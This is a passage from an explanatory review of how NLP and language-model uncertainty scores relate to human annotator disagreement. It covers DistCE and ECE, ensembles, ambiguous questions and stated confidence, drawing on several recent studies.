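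More votes reduce sampling error, but they don't remove two other problems that Baan and colleagues acknowledge. One is noise from careless annotators. If a tenth of a crowd picked among three labels at random, an obvious answer would get about 93% of the votes, and a model that correctly gave it a probability of 1 would have a DistCE of 0.07. Strict checks on ChaosNLI's workers keep this noise small, but many datasets have weaker checks.

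A single distribution may also hide groups that judge differently. Suppose half the annotators come from a group that splits 90/10 and half from a group that splits 10/90. Together they split 50/50, so a model that predicts 50/50 has a DistCE of zero, although it is off by 40 points for each group. Collecting more votes from the same mixture would only make the 50/50 estimate more precise.

### Results for newer models

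Models newer than RoBERTa don't track human disagreement well either. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), with Plank as a co-author, tested 13 open vision-language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They started from 225 SNLI pairs originally labeled "neutral". SNLI's premises are photo captions, so they could replace each caption with its photo and have the same five people judge both versions.

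On the text versions, the two most accurate models matched the majority label 91.4% of the time. Most of these items still had a neutral majority, so a model could do well by answering "neutral" very often. On the photos, the best accuracy was 61.8%. The average distance between model and human distributions, the same measure as DistCE, ranged from 0.185 to 0.337 on text and from 0.388 to 0.561 on photos.

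Much of the best text result, a DistCE of 0.185, could be noise in the votes. With five votes per item, even a perfect model would have an average DistCE of about 0.12 on items where 90% of people agree and 0.17 where 70% do. Noise can't account for the results on photos.

Riedler and colleagues also checked whether models were more uncertain on the items that people were more uncertain about. They measured human uncertainty by the entropy of the labels and by how unsure the annotators said they were. The median correlation with the models' entropy was 0.235 on text and 0.147 on photos, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the items.

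The annotators were usually confident even when they disagreed. On a scale from 1 to 6, their average confidence on text was 5.39 for unanimous items and 4.67 for items that split three to two, and the figures for photos were similar. This suggests that close splits often occur because people are fairly sure of different answers, though the study had only 21 annotators, three of whom co-wrote the paper.

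Language models show a similar weakness when labelling emotions. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two open models to label 2,000 Reddit comments with 28 categories, including "neutral". They collected 40 answers per comment from each model and compared the spread of those answers with the spread of labels from three to five people. Model entropy correlated with human entropy at 0.20 to 0.24 for all four models, compared with 0.47 for a small RoBERTa model trained on the same kind of comments.

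The weak results in both studies must come partly from the human votes, since the entropy of three to five votes is a poor estimate of how much people disagree. But RoBERTa's 0.47 on the same votes shows that noise in the votes isn't the only cause, and that training on the task helps. Neither study included the largest current models, so the strongest systems may do better.

Inoshita and colleagues also give a real example of a model with a good average but poor predictions on single items. On a second dataset, where people rated the emotion in sentences on numerical scales, Qwen3-8B had the smallest average error of the four models because it kept its ratings close to the middle. Its ratings varied only about half as much as the human ones and followed the differences between sentences less closely than GPT-5.4-mini's did.

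The item-by-item approach also works for text generation, where there are no fixed labels to count. In *What Comes Next?* (2023), Plank and colleagues compared how much people's responses to the same input vary in wording, grammar and meaning with how much a model's responses vary.

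## Model confidence or human label variation

The 2022 measures score a classifier by how closely its probabilities match people's votes. This is fair only if the probabilities are meant to represent votes, but many researchers use probabilities to judge whether the model's answer is right. In the 2024 position paper, Baan and colleagues separate these two uses and argue against using one set of probabilities for both.

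### Two readings of a probability

On the model-error reading, a probability of 0.7 is the chance that the model's answer is correct. Confidence calibration tests this over many predictions, because a single answer is either right or wrong.

If a predicted probability represents human label variation, 0.7 means that 70% of people would choose that label for the input. One can check this by asking enough people to label that input, without looking at any others.

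Common explanations of calibration fit both readings. Baan and colleagues quote Desai and Durrett (2020), who write that if a calibrated model gives an event a probability of 70%, "the event should occur 70% of the time". The event could be that the model's answer matches the gold label, or that a person gives the input a certain label. Suppose a model puts 35% on entailment for the loom pair. That is exactly right if the event is a person choosing entailment, since 35 of 100 people did. But entailment is also the gold label, so if the event is a match with that label, a model that gave such low probabilities to all its correct answers would be badly underconfident.

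If "correct" means agreeing with a randomly chosen person, as in sampled-label ECE, a model whose probabilities match the vote shares on every input satisfies both readings, model confidence and human label variation. If "correct" means matching a majority label or a fact, a model can satisfy one reading without satisfying the other.

### What an even split can mean

Suppose a classifier gives each of the three NLI labels a probability of one third. People may really split that way, as they nearly did on the loom pair. Or the text may be unlike anything in the training data, so that the model has no basis for preferring any label. In that case a person might be able to answer at once, whereas no amount of checking will produce a single right answer if people disagree. The user needs to know which it is, and the three numbers are the same either way. (Even a correct estimate of an even split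 doesn't mean that individuals are unsure, since Riedler and colleagues found annotators mostly confident on close splits.)

Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric if it lies in the data or the question, and epistemic if it comes from gaps in what the model has learned. More training data can reduce epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty. Baan and colleagues connect the label-variation reading with aleatoric uncertainty and the model-error reading with epistemic uncertainty. The second connection is only approximate. If 60% of people choose one label and 40% another, a model that has learned these proportions exactly has no epistemic uncertainty, but its top label still has a 40% chance of differing from a random person's.

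Ordinary training gives a model no way to represent uncertainty about its own parameters. It searches for one setting of them that makes the training labels as probable as possible, usually with some penalty on extreme settings. The trained network computes one distribution for each input and stores nothing about other settings that would have fit the labels about as well. Two networks with different random starting points might predict 90/10 and 10/90 on an unfamiliar input. Ordinary training produces only one of these networks, and its prediction would look confident on its own.

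Training on single labels doesn't reliably teach a model human variation either. A model can learn variation directly only if the labels show it, and most datasets record one label per input. The model still gives some probability to the other labels, partly because its capacity is limited and partly because training penalizes extreme parameter values. That probability may resemble human disagreement, but training doesn't ensure it.

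Baan and colleagues consider it equally important to warn of errors, which makes a system more trustworthy, and to represent different human judgments, which makes it fairer. They call using one distribution for both "limiting" but don't say it is impossible. They recommend using the predictive distribution to represent human variation and a separate signal to warn of errors. They also accept that a calibration test can be informative about a model that nobody designed to be calibrated.

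### Separate signals for errors

The most direct signal comes from a second model trained to predict the classifier's mistakes. It can use the classifier's probabilities along with features of the input. Researchers in machine translation already do something similar when they estimate a translation's quality without a reference translation.

Bayesian methods instead use many plausible parameter settings. The exact calculation requires too much computation for neural networks, so researchers approximate it, for instance with an ensemble of separately trained networks. The entropy of the ensemble's average prediction minus the average entropy of its members' predictions is called mutual information, and it measures how much the members disagree.

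| Two members' predictions | Average prediction | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 and 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 90/10 and 10/90 | 50/50 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

The average prediction is an even split in both rows, but only the second row shows doubt about the model itself.

Other methods measure how far a new input lies from the training data and rate answers to distant inputs as less reliable. They are less likely to catch a mistake on an input similar to the training data. To test any of these signals, one can use it to pick the questions the system is most likely to get wrong, let the system decline them, and see whether its accuracy on the rest improves.

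Representing human variation mainly requires better data. Baan and colleagues want several labels per input, along with records of how researchers recruited the annotators, the annotators' backgrounds and expertise, and their instructions and incentives. With such records, researchers can model groups or individual annotators separately, which isn't possible with a single pooled distribution.

Some datasets aren't meant to contain label variation. In 2022, Röttger and colleagues distinguished guidelines that invite annotators to express their own beliefs from guidelines that prescribe one belief for everyone to apply. For example, a platform might prescribe which insults break its rules, and annotators should follow those rules even if they dislike them. Baan and colleagues say that prescriptive datasets have no data uncertainty by definition, so it is safe to train a model's probabilities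 to indicate error, even by minimizing ECE directly. In practice, guidelines can't foresee every case, so some real disagreement will probably remain.

### Tests on language models

Language models answer open questions, so researchers often estimate their uncertainty by sampling several answers and checking how much they vary. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove that this works when a question has one right answer and that the guarantee disappears when it has several. They write $p^*$ for the true distribution of answers and $p$ for the model's, and divide the total uncertainty into two parts:

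$$-\sum_c p^*_c \ln p_c = H(p^*) + \text{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)$$

The entropy $H(p^*)$ is the aleatoric part, and the KL divergence is the epistemic part. The divergence is zero whenever the model matches the true distribution, however spread out that distribution is.

The positive theorems assume that aleatoric uncertainty is zero, so exactly one answer is right. The epistemic uncertainty is then $-\ln$ of the probability the model gives to that answer. With two possible answers, an entropy of at least 0.61 means that the model gives neither more than 70%, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.36.

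Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee because a model can be confidently wrong, so the theorem for this case also requires the model's average loss to be small. Suppose the average loss is 0.05 and, in 80% of cases, the model gives at least 90% probability to one of two answers. Each confident mistake has a loss of at least 2.3, so confident mistakes make up at most about 2% of all cases, or just under 3% of the confident ones.

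Once several answers can be right, neither bound holds. Tomov and colleagues show that for any prediction over $K$ answers, one possible true distribution makes the epistemic uncertainty zero and another makes it at least $\ln K$. If a model predicts 50/50, its epistemic uncertainty is zero when the true distribution is 50/50 and 0.69 when it is 100/0. No formula that uses only the prediction can distinguish these cases, which confirms the 2024 paper's point about even splits.

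Ensembles don't fully solve the problem. If two members are each certain of a different answer, their mutual information is at its maximum, even though their average prediction is exactly right if the true split is 50/50. This limits one of the remedies in the 2024 paper. The proofs don't show how often such cases occur, so Tomov and colleagues also ran experiments.

They estimated the true distributions by counting how often Wikipedia supports each answer. For a question asking for one component of the fire triangle, the counts were 32 for fuel, 31 for heat and 25 for oxygen. They then tested seven uncertainty estimators on six models. They scored each estimator by concordance, the chance that it gives the higher uncertainty to whichever of two questions has the larger epistemic error. Random guessing scores 0.5.

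| Dataset | Valid answers per question | Concordance |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | One | 0.65–0.91 |
| MAQA* | Often several | 0.49–0.65 |
| AmbigQA* | Often several | 0.56–0.67 |

The drop is large, but Wikipedia counts are not human judgments. It isn't obvious that a good model should name fuel slightly more often than oxygen, yet a model that named each a third of the time would have a small "error" under this definition. The proofs support the 2024 argument better because they hold for any true distribution, including one made of human votes.

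Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, avoided estimating a true distribution by checking only whether answers were right. They wrote matched versions of 539 questions, including one version with a unique answer and one that accepted any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." They scored 16 uncertainty methods by the Prediction Rejection Ratio (PRR). To calculate it, one removes answers in order of uncertainty, starting with the most uncertain, and plots the accuracy of those that remain:

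$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{method}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{perfect}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

AUC is the area under that curve. A PRR of 1 means the method removes every wrong answer before any right one, and 0 means it does no better than removing answers at random.

All 16 methods did worse on questions with several valid answers. The score for semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures the spread over the groups, fell from 0.589 to 0.429. This is a clear drop but still far from random, so the near-random results of Tomov and colleagues are probably partly due to their choice of target. *MAQA* (2024), the source of one of their datasets, also reports a decline on questions with several answers, and a smaller decline on questions with ambiguous wording.

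### Giving an error predictor information about ambiguity

If ambiguity makes uncertainty scores misleading, giving an error predictor information about ambiguity should improve it. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this with six uncertainty metrics, five models and three question-answering datasets. They trained a classifier to estimate how likely a question is to be ambiguous. One design uses this estimate to weight two error predictors, one specialized in ambiguous questions and the other in unambiguous ones. Another uses it to adjust a single predictor's score.

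The table shows PRR for one model, Qwen3-14B, with the two specialized predictors. Here MI is an uncertainty metric that repeatedly prompts the model with its earlier answers. The last column replaces the classifier's estimates with the yes-or-no labels it was trained to predict. Human annotators supplied these labels for AmbigQA. TriviaQA has none, so Staliūnaitė and colleagues generated them with a language model.

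| Dataset and metric | No ambiguity information | Estimated ambiguity | Ambiguity labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| AmbigQA, all six metrics | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA, MI | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 |
| TriviaQA, all six metrics | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

The gains are often large for single metrics but only one or two points when the predictor has all six. On TriviaQA, adjusting a single predictor's score did a little better, raising the combined result to 0.813.

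Estimated ambiguity often helps more than the labels do, which is also odd. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded estimate is more useful than a yes-or-no label. That can hardly explain the MI row, where the estimates nearly triple the score and the labels slightly lower it. More likely, the ambiguity classifier also picks up information about errors that has little to do with ambiguity. Noise in the TriviaQA labels may also explain part of the difference.

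The gains are also uncertain for two other reasons. Staliūnaitė and colleagues chose their settings on the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions they used for the final scores, which tends to inflate results. The third dataset, of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, had only 234 training examples and gave erratic results. With semantic entropy, PRR rose from 0.086 to 0.533 in one design and fell to −0.545 in the other.

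Still, the study gives some support to keeping the two signals separate. Errors were only marginally easier to predict for models trained specifically to produce a variety of valid answers, and these models still benefited from the ambiguity estimates. Better coverage of human answers evidently doesn't remove the need for an error signal.

### When a question has a right answer

When a question has a right answer, the share of people who choose an answer is not the probability that it is right. Wagner and Abend (2026) make this objection in *Express Your Doubts* to the 2022 paper, which counts a model as calibrated if its probabilities equal the vote shares. They point to majority voting, where, as Singer and colleagues explained, independent mistakes lower the majority's share even when its answer is almost certainly right. Vote shares can also be too high for a wrong answer. Wagner and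 Abend cite a survey of American adults in which about 10% believed that Earth is flat, but a model with access to the evidence shouldn't give that claim a 10% probability.

This objection does apply to the 2022 definition, even on parts of ChaosNLI. For the pair about the woman wearing headphones, 93 of 100 people chose neutral. If the other seven misread the sentence, the chance that neutral is right is close to 100%. A prediction of 93% would then match the vote perfectly but be underconfident about the answer. The objection is weak for the loom pair, though, because no fact beyond people's judgments determines the answer. Wagner and Abend accept that majority voting helps in some domains and not in others, and they complain that the 2022 paper ignores the difference. That seems a little harsh, since the paper's argument concerns tasks on which people inherently disagree.

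The 2024 paper already treats confidence and label variation as different quantities, and it accepts calibration against a single answer where guidelines prescribe one. Wagner and Abend acknowledge the distinction but object that the paper still looks for both quantities in a model's output probabilities.

Their reason is that a language model's best answer need not reflect the probabilities of events. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a user asks a model to predict the next toss. The model will be right most often if it always answers "heads", so its token probability for "heads" (the probability it gives to producing that word next) should be close to 100%. To learn the chance of heads, the user should ask for it and have the model write "60%".

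Wagner and Abend make an exception for models trained specifically to estimate probabilities. A classifier trained on human vote shares seems to qualify, so their argument mostly concerns general-purpose language models. Those models have a further problem, because a user usually sees only one sampled answer. If a model reproduced the survey, about one user in ten would read that Earth is flat. A written summary of how opinion divides would avoid this, as does a classifier that displays the probability of every label.

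Researchers still disagree about whether a general-purpose model's output probabilities should represent human variation at all. An advantage of stated probabilities is that a model could give an estimated vote share and a separate figure for how reliable that estimate is. Wagner and Abend admit that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated and become impractical for long answers, but they regard these as weaknesses of current models that further training can fix.

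Goloburda and colleagues found that stated confidence had the second-best PRR of 16 methods on questions with one answer (0.611), but the worst on questions with several (0.262). Newer models may do better, since the models tested, such as GPT-4.1, are well behind current ones, and stated confidence on single-answer questions tended to improve with model size. But asking a model for a number doesn't by itself determine what the number refers to.

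### Naming the target

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, deal with this by naming the target of every ECE they report. They had seven language models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under 12 task designs, with three runs of each. The designs varied whether the model judged both categories together, whether it received one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. They compared the stated confidence with four kinds of agreement.

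| Target of the ECE | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, another run | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Same model, another task design | 0.050 | 0.059 |
| One randomly chosen human | 0.218 | 0.163 |
| Human majority label | 0.160 | 0.111 |

The same confidence scores can be well or badly calibrated depending on which labels they are compared with. For offensive language, the expected calibration error (ECE) is more than four times as high against one human's labels as against labels from another task design. A low ECE against the model's own labels shows only that its confidence matches how often it repeats the same label, which may be wrong.

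Asking for confidence also raised the share of tweets labeled offensive by 2.3 percentage points, and showing six tweets at once lowered the average confidence for that category by 6.6 points. A full description of a calibration score would therefore include both the target and how the researchers obtained the confidence. For example, the 0.14 that Baan and colleagues reported for RoBERTa is an ECE computed from the model's output probabilities against the human majority label. Sampled-label ECE instead uses one randomly chosen human's label as the target.
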